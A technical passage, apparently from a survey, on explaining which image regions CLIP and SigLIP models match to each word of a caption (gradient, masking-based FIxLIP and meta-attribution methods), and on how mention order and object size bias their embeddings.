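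Real mistakes are even harder to detect. On 400 captions written by captioning models and checked by people, ViT-H/14 found a wrong phrase in 34.8% of cases. On prompts for image generators, with the threshold that gave the best balance, it caught 51.6% of the wrong words, but only 36.5% of the words it flagged were wrong. With a stricter threshold, 48.7% of the flagged words were wrong, but it caught only 23.1% of the wrong words. Wrong nouns were the easiest to catch. It caught fewer than one in ten wrong numbers, so it would usually miss "two butterflies" used for a single butterfly.

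A joint query is more likely to cause false alarms because CLIP4DM gives each word one number for the whole picture. If "butterfly" has +3 on the butterfly, −2 on the cat and −2 on the apple, its total is −1, which makes it look like a wrong word although the butterfly is there. The word-by-patch table would show the +3. It would be sensible to use the fast method to find suspicious words, then check their rows in the table before deciding that an object is missing.

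### Hidden layers and reference inputs

Moeller and colleagues' table has two weaknesses. The first is that its "patches" are hidden-layer vectors rather than pieces of the picture. Going back to the pixels would take a lot of computing, so Moeller and colleagues stop at the second-last hidden layer of each encoder. By then, most of the 12 layers of a base-size CLIP have already moved information between positions, so the vector at the butterfly's position may contain something about the cat. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP's patches often attend to unrelated regions, which suggests that this mixing happens in practice.

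The strongest patch falls in the right box 79% of the time, so the information can't be completely mixed up. A hit is therefore still fairly good evidence of a match, but a miss is harder to interpret because the model may have used the right object after information about it had moved elsewhere.

The class token and the end marker cause a related problem. By the second-to-last layer, they have already collected much of the information they will pass on, and the part of the score that runs through them is not attributed to any patch or noun. A user can check how large this part is by summing the entries for the nouns and patches and comparing the total with $\Delta$.

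The second weakness is the choice of reference. Moeller and colleagues assume that a black image and a row of padding tokens score close to zero with anything, in which case $\Delta$ is about the same as the score. In the example above, those scores are not close to zero, and the table accounts for 0.12 of the 0.25. This is a problem only if a reader takes the table as an account of the full 0.25. Checking the assumption takes three extra scores per pair, and the score of the black image with the padding tokens is the same for every pair with the same amount of padding.

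A black image is also a less neutral reference for some captions than for others. It is a reasonable match for "a cat at night", so subtracting its score removes part of what the user wanted explained. Measuring from black could also make dark objects look less important than bright ones. The straight line from the reference to the photograph causes some trouble too, because the points along it are mixtures of hidden vectors that real pictures may never produce.

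The finding that 65.6% of cross-attributions are negative most needs checking, because changing the reference image can flip signs more easily than it moves peaks. Repeating the two-object test with a grey image and a blurred copy of the photograph as references would show how many of them stay negative.

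## Matching words to regions by masking

The gradient method starts from hidden layers, where the vector at the butterfly's position may already contain information about the cat. Masking avoids this problem by hiding some of the input patches and words and running the model on the rest. The tester works out from many such runs which words and patches raised the score together. This needs no gradients, so the same procedure works on CLIP and SigLIP, but it takes a very large number of runs.

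Baniecki and colleagues call their version FIxLIP, short for faithful interaction explanations of language-image pre-training models. They designed the four-tile test to evaluate it.

### Words and patches as players

FIxLIP uses cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the players are image patches and text tokens, and the value $\nu(M)$ of a group $M$ is the similarity score the model returns when only the players in $M$ are visible. FIxLIP greys out hidden patches and excludes hidden tokens from the text encoder's attention, but always keeps the start and end markers.

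Take the word "apple" and one patch of the apple, and hold everything else fixed. Suppose the model returns these scores:

| | Patch hidden | Patch visible |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" hidden | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| "apple" visible | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The word alone adds 0.01 and the patch alone adds 0.02. The remaining 0.06 (0.24 − 0.16 − 0.17 + 0.15) is their interaction, which appears only when both are visible. Moeller and colleagues apply the same four-term contrast to the whole picture and the whole caption.

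The result depends on what else is visible, because the patch adds less if its neighbour already shows most of the apple. Game theory therefore averages over many groups. For a single player $i$ among $n$, the average has the form

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\not\ni i} w(T)\,\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\})-\nu(T)\big]$$

The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, so a single group $T$ has weight $w(T)=1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{|T|}\big)$, while the Banzhaf value weights all groups equally, at $1/2^{n-1}$ each. Most groups contain about half the players, so the Banzhaf value depends mainly on inputs that are about half masked. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the complete input and the fully masked one, which Banzhaf values generally do not.

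For a pair of players, the four-term contrast replaces the bracket. The weighted Banzhaf version keeps each of the other players with a chosen probability $p$ and takes the expected contrast. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) derives these values by approximating a game with a simpler one. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also treats interactions as terms of a best approximation, and proves that when all groups count equally, the highest-order terms are the Banzhaf interactions. A tester can therefore get all the pair effects from one regression instead of averaging contrasts for each pair.

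### The regression and the role of p

FIxLIP approximates the score of any masked input by a constant, an effect for each visible player and an effect for each visible pair:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

It chooses the numbers $e$ that minimise

$$\sum_{M}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

The weight on the squared error is the probability of drawing mask $M$ when each player stays visible with probability $p$. There are too many masks to try all of them, so FIxLIP draws masks at random with these probabilities and fits the formula by least squares. The effects $e_{ij}$ that join a word to a patch are the attributions $A_{w,p}$ used in the pointing games.

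The coarser CLIP grid has 49 patches and the example caption has about eight tokens, which makes about 57 players. On average, about 40 of them stay visible when $p$ is 0.7, and about 17 when it is 0.3. Baniecki and colleagues favour higher values because heavily masked pictures and captions look unlike anything in the training data. In their tests, explanations fitted at 0.7 predicted the scores of sparse masks drawn at 0.3 much better than explanations fitted at 0.3 predicted the scores of masks drawn at 0.7.

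For a joint query, $p$ also determines how often the other names are left unmasked. When FIxLIP measures the effect of "apple" on a patch, "cat" and "butterfly" are both visible in 49% of masks at $p=0.7$. At $p=0.3$, both are visible in only 9% of masks, and neither is visible in 49%. The map for "apple" at $p=0.3$ therefore mostly describes shorter captions, which is a drawback if the aim is to explain how the model handles all three names together.

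Even at 0.7, the complete picture and caption almost never appear together in the sample, so the fitted value for the full pair is an extrapolation and may not equal the score the user saw. Adding up all the fitted effects and comparing the total with that score is a quick check.

The pair effects also collapse into a single map. Player $i$ gets

$$e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$$

because each partner is present with probability $p$. In the running example, the apple tile has −1 with "cat", +4 with "apple" and +1 with "butterfly". If its own effect is 0.5 and it has no interactions with other tiles, its value in the single map is 0.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.3 at $p=0.7$, and 1.7 at $p=0.3$. The brightness of the single map thus depends on $p$ even when the underlying effects are the same.

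### What the masking costs

Baniecki and colleagues use up to $2^{21}$ masked pairs, or about 2.1 million, for each explanation. This is practical because a dual encoder encodes pictures and texts separately. FIxLIP encodes a set of masked pictures and a set of masked captions, then scores every combination. For the 57-player example, the method's rule for choosing the size of each set gives about 237 captions and 8,870 pictures. About 9,100 encoder runs therefore produce all 2.1 million scores. In tests on SigLIP 2, this made the model's computation over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

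These scores are not independent, since 8,870 of them share each masked caption. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this reuse does not bias the estimated fitting error. But in this example their bound guarantees only the precision of about 231 independent scores, because the smaller of the two sets limits the guarantee. The actual precision is probably much better. When the caption is short, a tester could avoid the problem by running every masked version and weighting each by its probability, since eight tokens have only 256 masked versions.

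There are also many pair effects. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens give 226 players and 25,425 pairs. Of those pairs, 19,110 join two patches, 435 join two tokens, and only 5,880 join a token to a patch.

For the pointing game on larger models, Baniecki and colleagues fit only the pairs that combine a word with an image patch, leaving out word-word and patch-patch pairs. Each word or patch is masked independently of the others, so this omission makes the word-patch effects noisier but does not bias them.

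Their other shortcut is riskier for joint queries. It first computes one number per player, keeps the 72 players with the largest absolute values, and fits the 2,556 pairs among them. An apple patch with +4 for "apple" and −2 for each of the other names could have a total near zero and be dropped before the method fits any pairs.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* reduces the number of runs by fitting decision trees instead of the linear formula. Trees can represent effects among more than two players, and the paper gives a fast way to compute the exact pair effects from the trees. With 1,000 to 100,000 masked pairs, its explanations of two CLIP models did better on insertion and deletion than those from the original regression. An optional correction for the trees' errors took about ten times as long and did not help. The paper did not test whether the trees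 also match words to regions better.

### Results on the four tiles

The table shows pointing game recognition (PGR) for CLIP ViT-B/32. Baniecki and colleagues call the gradient method of Moeller and colleagues "XCLIP". The last row shows the best score a single map can reach if all words share it and it has no negative values.

| Method | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
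| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Limit for one shared map | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Grad-ECLIP is close to the limit with two names and reaches it with three, so practically all of its decline comes from the measure itself. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* reports a later rerun in which Grad-ECLIP and GAME both score exactly 0.25 with four names on every model tested, with an error of 0.00. If these scores reflected a real property of the models, they would vary at least a little.

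Only the first column is a fair test of first-order methods, and the differences there are small. They are even smaller after allowing for the chance score, which is 0.25 for an even map without negative values and 0.5 for a map with random signs. Grad-ECLIP covers 57% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, XCLIP covers 46%, and FIxLIP at $p=0.7$ covers 66%. The table therefore supports using second-order methods when a caption names several objects, but it is weak evidence that they locate a single object better.

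XCLIP improves sharply when captions name two objects instead of one, while FIxLIP hardly changes. This may be because XCLIP's entries must add up to the whole contrast between the real pair and the references. When the caption contains only one name, that word's entries have to include whatever the picture shares with captions in general, which could make its entries on the wrong tiles positive. With more names, this common part would be divided among more words. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the longer captions also name different objects.

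The best value of $p$ differed between the two models. On ViT-B/32, $p = 0.7$ scored highest of the three values, but on ViT-B/16 its score fell to between 0.75 and 0.78, while $p = 0.5$ scored 0.80 or 0.81 at every caption length. The Shapley version scored about as well as the others on ViT-B/32 with a sixteenth as many masked pairs, each drawn independently, so the millions of recombined scores seem to add little on this test.

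### Why XCLIP does worse on insertion and deletion

On COCO pictures, the ranking of XCLIP and FIxLIP reverses, with FIxLIP better at predicting which combinations of patches and words will score high or low. Baniecki and colleagues think that XCLIP fails because it covers only word-patch pairs. Predicting the score of a masked input also requires the effects of single patches and words, and of pairs within the picture or the caption. PGR counts only word-patch pairs, so these omissions don't lower XCLIP's PGR score.

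Suppose two cat patches each raise the score by 0.05 alone but by only 0.06 together, and a butterfly patch adds 0.03. If only two patches can stay, the best choice is one cat patch and the butterfly patch, for a total of 0.08. A table of word-patch effects can't record that the cat patches duplicate each other, so selecting patches from it would keep both. FIxLIP can record an effect of −0.04 between them, which leads to the better choice.

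The insertion and deletion test also favours FIxLIP because it hides patches and words in exactly the same way as the inputs whose scores FIxLIP's regression fits, with grey patches and switched-off words. XCLIP uses different reference inputs and starts from hidden layers. In the deletion test by Moeller and colleagues, which kept the caption fixed, their method clearly beat random removal.

The reversal also comes from only one CLIP model. On ViT-B/16, XCLIP ran out of memory for captions of more than 24 tokens, so Baniecki and colleagues left it out of that comparison. A user who wants to know which region "apple" matched has little reason to prefer FIxLIP based on this test. The test matters more to someone who wants to know how the score would change if part of the picture were missing.

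### Getting word maps from a single-map method

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* leaves the image intact, masks only words in the caption, and records how a first-order relevance map such as Grad-ECLIP's changes. It then uses the Shapley value to divide each patch's relevance among the words.

With three names there are eight possible captions, counting the empty one. Suppose Grad-ECLIP gives the apple tile these values:

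| Names in the caption | Relevance of the apple tile |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| cat | 0 |
| apple | 4 |
| butterfly | 1 |
| cat, apple | 3 |
| cat, butterfly | 0 |
| apple, butterfly | 6 |
| cat, apple, butterfly | 4 |

Adding "apple" raises the tile's relevance by 4 when the caption is empty, by 3 when it contains "cat", by 5 when it contains "butterfly", and by 4 when it contains both. The Shapley weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so "apple" gets a share of +4. The same calculation gives −1 for "cat" and +1 for "butterfly". The three shares add up to 4, the tile's relevance in the joint map, and they match the apple column of the running example.

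This divides a joint map exactly among its words, whereas maps made separately for each word are not guaranteed to add up to the joint map. The calculation also produces the map for each noun alone, so comparing the sum of those maps with the joint map would take almost no extra computation, though the paper does not report this comparison.

For CLIP ViT-B/16 on ten new sets of objects, Grad-ECLIP's PGR with four names rose from 0.25 to 0.84 and GAME's from 0.25 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 for FIxLIP and 0.86 for XCLIP. Four names need only 16 captions, so the method takes much less computation than FIxLIP. Scores differed by no more than 0.05 whether words were hidden by removing them, switching off attention to them or replacing them with a filler.

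Some of the gain may come from how the method produces negative values. Grad-ECLIP's map has none, but in the example above "cat" gets −1 on the apple tile because adding the word to the caption lowers that tile's relevance. If adding a name generally lowers the relevance of the other objects, the division will produce the negative values that raise the PGR score. Comparing the strongest patches for each word would be less sensitive to this effect.

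In the same paper, dividing the map among the caption's words was unnecessary when the caption named only one object. For SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16, a map based on the similarity between each patch and the caption scored 0.89 with one name, and 0.88 after the division. With four names, the division raised the score from 0.31 to 0.86.

### Comparing CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2

Baniecki and colleagues also ran FIxLIP on seven models to compare them by PGR.

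| Model | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

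The FIxLIP paper concludes that FIxLIP can explain SigLIP 2 more faithfully than CLIP, and smaller models more faithfully than larger ones. However, PGR does not measure faithfulness. A higher PGR score could mean that the model matches words to objects better, or that FIxLIP detects the model's matches more easily.

The SigLIP tests left out every caption with "goldfish" or "ipod", so the models were not all tested on the same object sets. It is less clear how CLIP was tested. Its ViT-B/32 scores are closest to the fuller results for $p=0.7$, and its ViT-B/16 scores are closest to those for $p=0.5$. No single published setting reproduces both rows, so the comparison may have used a different $p$ for each model or a different selection of pictures.

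The gap at 32-pixel patches may also come from the borders between tiles, which cut through 13 of CLIP's patches but none of SigLIP 2's. The two ViT-B/16 models are the better comparison because they share a grid, and SigLIP 2 still leads by 0.05 to 0.07.

The claim about size has less support. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size but divide the image into different numbers of patches. A finer grid gives FIxLIP more effects to estimate, and noisy estimates with the wrong sign lower PGR. Network size changes substantially only from B to L. With four names, SigLIP stayed at 0.84 across that change and SigLIP 2 fell from 0.87 to 0.85, but the number of patches also rose from 196 to 256.

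A stronger objection comes from the newer object sets. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* reports no exclusions, so all its models apparently saw the same sets. It also includes MetaCLIP 2, a much larger model of the CLIP type. The PGR scores with four names are:

| Model | FIxLIP | XCLIP | GAME, divided among words | Grad-ECLIP, divided among words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
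| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The ranking of the models depends on the explanation method. With FIxLIP, SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 comes first and MetaCLIP 2 last. With XCLIP, both SigLIP 2 models score far below the others and slightly below the 0.5 expected from random signs. The paper gives 0.25 as the random score, which makes 0.46 look like partial success.

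Three other methods find signs of matching in SigLIP 2, so the model is very unlikely to be matching words at chance level. The gradient method probably works poorly on SigLIP 2, perhaps because of the model's different pooling layer or an unsuitable reference input. FIxLIP's low score for MetaCLIP 2 may likewise reflect the difficulty of estimating so many effects. A difference in PGR is good evidence about two models only if several methods agree on it, and here they disagree even on whether CLIP or SigLIP 2 is better.

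### Grouping tokens into names and phrases

FIxLIP treats each token as a separate player, which works badly when the tokenizer splits a name, an especially serious problem in medicine. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) studies BiomedCLIP, a dual encoder trained on scientific images and captions. Its tokenizer can break "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot in the lungs, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP then spreads the relevance over these fragments and tests captions in which "sad" is visible but "dle" is not.

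The extension ParseFIxLIP merges tokens into larger units, called players, before masking, so that all the tokens of a player appear and disappear together. The simplest setting only reassembles whole words. Another merges noun phrases, and a third uses a grammar parser to join words with their modifiers. With the third setting, "saddle embolus" became one player and received most of the relevance, whereas the ungrouped version gave much of it to the general word "angiogram".

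When a tokenizer splits a name, grouping the tokens is also more accurate than adding up their effects afterwards. Suppose "butterfly" is split into "butter" and "fly", and a patch of the butterfly raises the score by 4 only when both pieces are visible. FIxLIP gives each piece its average effect over masks, which is $4p$. The two effects add up to 5.6 at $p=0.7$ and 2.4 at $p=0.3$, and equal the correct value of 4 only at $p=0.5$. Treating the whole name as a single player gives 4 at any $p$.

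If Baniecki and colleagues had combined tokens into whole words, they could have kept "goldfish" and "ipod" for the SigLIP models and compared all the models on all ten sets. This requires only a list of which tokens belong to which word, not a grammar parser.

The measured benefits of larger word groups are mixed. Rymarski and colleagues tested ParseFIxLIP on radiology images. For captions of fewer than ten words, joining words with their modifiers raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41, so the difference is small compared with the variation among images. For captions of more than 30 words, the ungrouped version did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the ungrouped version follows the model's scattered attention to unimportant words. If the model does respond to those words, though, a faithful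 explanation should include them.

They put more weight on adjusted $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in masked scores that the regression explains, minus a penalty for the number of effects fitted. On long captions, the ungrouped version scored much lower, falling below zero for two samples. They attribute this to the penalty, because this version has more than 70 players. But 70 players have about 2,500 effects, and with the stated 50,000 masks the penalty could lower $R^2$ by only about 0.05. So either the fit was already close to useless before the penalty, or the evaluation used far fewer masks.

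Grouping words can also hide what a joint query is meant to test. Grammar parsers often attach the later items of a list to the first one, so "apple" and "butterfly" may count as dependents of "cat". If the grouping rule follows those links, all three names become one player with one map. Printing the groups before running any masks shows whether this has happened.

Captions with properties need even more care, because if "red apple" is one player, its map cannot show whether the model connected "red" with the apple or with something else in the picture. In one of the medical examples, joining "left" or "right" to "breast" moved the relevance to the correct side of the image, which is useful for reading the explanation. But to find out how the model uses "left", the tester would have to treat "left" and "breast" as separate players.

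## How order of mention and object size tilt the result

A model can match every name in a joint query to the right object and still give the names very unequal weight. In the caption "a cat, an apple and a butterfly", the cat comes first and is probably the largest of the three in the photograph. Both its position and its size seem to give it more weight.

In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of mention order and object size separately. They rendered the scenes of their ComCO dataset in Blender, a 3D graphics program, which let them set the number, position and size of the objects. The dataset has about 190,000 pictures, each showing two to five objects. The 72 kinds of object come mostly from COCO and include cats and apples. For the size tests, one object in each picture is larger than the rest, and its position varies. The captions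 list the objects, as in "pizza and apple and desk".

### The first name in the caption

To find out which name dominates a caption's vector, Abbasi and colleagues compared it with the vectors of all the single names and noted which was closest. This test uses no pictures. They also trained a simple classifier for each place in the list, which had to identify the object named in that place from the caption vector alone. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* gives these percentages for captions with three names:

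| Model | Closest: 1st name | Closest: 2nd | Closest: 3rd | Classifier: 1st name | Classifier: 2nd | Classifier: 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 55.7 | 28.3 | 16.0 | 88.0 | 45.8 | 63.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 57.7 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 90.9 | 49.7 | 83.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION | 66.9 | 23.5 | 9.6 | 99.3 | 58.6 | 64.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 72.2 | 19.1 | 8.7 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 74.2 |
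| CLIP ViT-H/14, XLM-RoBERTa text encoder | 43.6 | 31.4 | 25.1 | 99.2 | 53.3 | 57.2 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 61.1 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 96.9 | 70.3 | 29.3 |

If all three names had equal weight, each would be the closest in about 33% of cases. In every model, the first name is the closest much more often than that, and the third least often.

The two tests agree only about the first name, although Abbasi and colleagues describe them as consistent. The classifiers recover the last name more often than the middle one in every model except SigLIP. They must also identify each object's place in the caption, which is harder than detecting that it was named. A caption vector that contained all three objects but not their order would lead to a score of about 33% for every place. A low score for the middle name may therefore mean that the vector contains "apple" but not that it came second.

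The first object named also has an advantage in real captions, though less consistently. In COCO captions that mention four objects, the first was the closest in 35.2% of cases for OpenAI's CLIP, 49.5% for SigLIP and 67.9% for the LAION model, compared with 25% for an even split. These figures may also reflect caption writers' tendency to name the main subject first.

### Reordering the names

Abbasi and colleagues then tested whether order affects the matching of captions to pictures. Each ComCO picture had a correct caption and a wrong one that named an absent object, and the model had to give the correct one the higher score. When the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object, OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 99.6% of the time. When those two names came last, it succeeded 52.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. SigLIP's rate fell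 from 99.5% to 72.4%. On COCO pictures, with captions that GPT-4o rewrote, OpenAI's CLIP's rate fell from 63.5% to 26.4%.

A model that ignored the last name would score about 50%, so a score of 26.4% needs another explanation. The wrong captions must have had some advantage, perhaps because they began with a more prominent object. A companion paper, *Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), describes a test that deliberately gives the wrong caption this advantage. Both captions initially begin with the largest object and differ only in the last name. The test then moves the largest object to the end of the correct caption and leaves the wrong one unchanged. On ComCO, OpenAI's CLIP fell from 80.5% to 60.7% and SigLIP from 84.7% to 74.1%. These drops are a better estimate of the effect of reordering, because only the word order of the correct caption changes.

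A simple remedy is to encode each name separately and combine the vectors. In the harder version of the first test, this raised the score of OpenAI's CLIP from 52.2% to 88.6% and that of SigLIP from 72.4% to 99.1%. Averaging the vectors removes the order effect because an average is the same in any order. But Prakash and colleagues found that when the phrases described attributes, averaging their vectors made retrieval much worse than using the joint caption. The remedy may work only for plain lists of objects, and only when the model is choosing between two captions.

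### Position in longer captions

The first name in a list also comes near the start of the text, and that position could matter by itself. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting one to five copies of the sentence "This is a photo." before a caption. The captions were the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions, about 47 CLIP tokens on average. The added sentences have almost no meaning, but retrieval got worse for all four models tested. It fell most for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, with a very large drop after only one or two copies.

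Part of that drop may come from the limit on text length. SigLIP accepts at most 64 tokens, and its versions of these captions already averaged about 44. If each filler takes about five tokens, four or five fillers would push the end of an average caption past the limit. The limit matters less for the drop after the first filler.

Lavoie and colleagues also swapped the two sentences, which adds no text, and SigLIP 2's accuracy at finding the right caption for a picture fell by 8.5 percentage points. But *CLIP Is Shortsighted* reports in its supplement that on Urban1k, a set of street scenes with long captions, the swap changed the picture-search score of OpenAI's CLIP by only +0.1 points.

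Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, isolated the effect of position more strictly. They cut each Urban1k caption into six segments, kept one, replaced the others with padding, and moved the kept segment through all six positions. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, ranked the right picture first 58.1% of the time when the opening segment was in its usual place, but only 27.8% of the time when it was at the end. TULIP, which encodes relative rather than absolute positions, had its rate fall from 66% to 6.5% when the segment moved only two places.

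These shifts are much longer than any in the running example, whose three names all fall within the first eight tokens. Wu and Albreiki found a weaker position effect when they tested ordinary CLIP on short COCO captions, even though they moved the words across the whole text window. But ComCO's lists show a strong first-name effect despite being only a few words long. Being early in the text and being first in a list may therefore be separate advantages.

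A filler sentence before a plain list of names would help separate them. The closest existing test is a longer ComCO template that puts "This vibrant display features a stunning" before the first object and adds a description to every object. With three objects, the first name's share fell from 57.7% to 43.4% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. In a similar dataset of simple shapes, it fell to 24.1%, below the shares of both other names. This model's results on the shapes clearly don't fit Abbasi and colleagues' statement that the pattern for long captions resembles the one for short captions.

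In the long-template results, the shares count only captions whose closest single name was one of the names in the caption. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, that was 52.4% of the three-object ComCO captions. For SigLIP it was less than 0.1%, so its reported 100% share for the first name means very little.

### Causal attention and the end marker

CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, so later words can't affect earlier ones. This could favour the first name because information about "cat" can reach the end marker through "apple" and "butterfly" as well as directly. If we count only the three names and the end marker, two layers provide four routes from "cat" to the end marker, three from "apple" and two from "butterfly".

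Most CLIP models, including the LAION and DataComp models in the table, use causal attention and take the text vector from the end marker. The XLM-RoBERTa model and SigLIP let every position draw on every other, but the first name still has the largest share in both. Abbasi and colleagues conclude from the XLM-RoBERTa model that the attention mechanism does not cause the bias. That goes too far, since this model also has the weakest first-name effect in the table. The results show that the bias can occur without causal attention, but causal attention could strengthen the effect.

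A fair comparison would train two models that differ only in this respect. *DiT-Air* (2025) comes close, comparing a CLIP model that uses causal attention and the last token with one that uses two-way attention and averages the tokens. The two performed about equally well at classification and retrieval, but the paper reports no test of name order.

Pooling at the end marker seems to matter little in long captions. When Lavoie and colleagues trained Long-CLIP with an average over all tokens instead, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the score by 11.0 points, compared with 10.4 for the original design.

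Image generators offer more direct evidence about causal attention, because some of them use CLIP's text encoder. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 400 prompts that each named two animals. Only the first animal appeared in 46% of the pictures, and only the second in 20%. When they swapped the names, the figures were 47% and about 22%, so the advantage depended on position rather than on the animal. They then replaced the second animal's vector with one from a prompt that named it alone, which removed the information it had picked up from the first. The ratio of first-only to second-only pictures fell from 2.3 to 1.45.

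These results do not carry over directly to CLIP's score, because the generator uses the vectors of all the tokens, while the score does not directly use the vectors of the words themselves. When the researchers hid the words' vectors and left only the start marker, end marker and padding, the second animal appeared alone in 42% of pictures and the first in 33%. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the padding also carries information about the prompt, because CLIP does not mask it. The generator's preference for the first animal may therefore come mainly from the words' own vectors.

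### Larger objects in the image vector

On the image side, Abbasi and colleagues compared the vector of each ComCO picture with the vectors of single-object pictures. For pictures of three objects, the closest match showed the large object in 74.2% of cases for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 80.6% for ViT-B/32, 90.5% for SigLIP and 91.3% for the LAION model. An even split would be about 33%.

These shares also add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out pictures whose closest match showed none of the objects. The ViT-B/32 figures for three objects exactly match 108, 7 and 19 out of 134 pictures, which would be a small sample from such a large dataset. With five objects, one model has shares of 50%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 0%, as two pictures would give. The three-object results are more reliable, but it would help to know how many pictures each share is based on.

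The classifier results support the size effect and avoid this problem. In pictures of two objects, the classifiers identified the large object from ViT-L/14's image vector 99.8% of the time and the small one 41.3% of the time. Scores for pictures with two or more small objects are harder to interpret, because the choice of which one counts as "small object 1" may be arbitrary. If so, a classifier could not reliably exceed 50% for each of two small objects, even if the vector encoded both.

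The effect is weaker in ordinary photographs. With OpenAI's CLIP, the largest object in four-object COCO pictures had a 43.0% share, compared with 28.8%, 17.1% and 11.0% for the others.

Abbasi and colleagues think that larger objects dominate because they fill more patches. In 8,000 pictures with one large and two small objects, they summed the class token's attention over each object's patches, and the large object had the highest total. This fits their explanation, but a sum over more patches will be higher even if every patch receives the same attention, so the test doesn't show that CLIP gives large objects more attention per patch.

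The explanation also needs adapting for SigLIP, which shows the size effect but pools its patches in a final attention layer instead of a class token (*No Hard Negatives Required*, 2026). A large object still supplies more patches to that layer, so the same reasoning could apply.

An object's place in the picture matters as well. Chew, Huang and colleagues (*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, 2026) tested how well 17 models of this type chose captions for photographs of two objects, such as a pot and a chair. The correct caption named both objects. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose it 62.9% of the time when one object was on top of the other, near the centre of the picture, and 31.9% when that object was beside or under the other. SigLIP's score fell from 97.1% to 69.6%, and all the other models did worse too. Objects underneath furniture may be harder to recognise for other reasons, but central objects also had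 an advantage when Chew and colleagues placed objects of the same size on plain textures.

Wu and Albreiki found a different pattern when they moved one visible segment of a picture across an otherwise blank image. CLIP usually did best with the segment at the beginning or end rather than in the middle. Nearly blank pictures are unusual, so Chew and colleagues' results are probably more relevant to the cat, apple and butterfly.

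### Where the two effects come from

Abbasi and colleagues propose that the size effect causes the first-name effect. If people tend to mention large objects first, and large objects dominate the image vector, contrastive training will push the caption vector towards the first name. To check whether large objects tend to be mentioned first, the researchers took 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, used a language model to extract the objects from the captions, and measured each object's area in the picture. The largest object came early in most captions, and COCO showed the same tendency.

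They also tested a LAION model after it had been trained on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion samples. The first name's share rose steadily, as it should if their explanation is right. But it would also rise if training strengthened any other preference for early words, so the cause can't be identified from the trend.

A third test used the real-life sizes of objects. The first name got a higher share in captions that named a large object followed by three medium ones than in captions that began with a small object. The size groups are rough, and the rhinoceros is listed as small. Cat, apple and butterfly are all in the small group, so this test predicts no difference between them.

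With four names, the vectors from Sentence-BERT, a text-only model, were closest to the last name in 33.6% of cases and to the first in 29.0%. This suggests that training with pictures contributes to CLIP's strong preference for the first name. However, Wu and Albreiki cite earlier work in which text-only retrieval models also favoured the beginning of a document after contrastive training, so a preference for what comes first may not require pictures.

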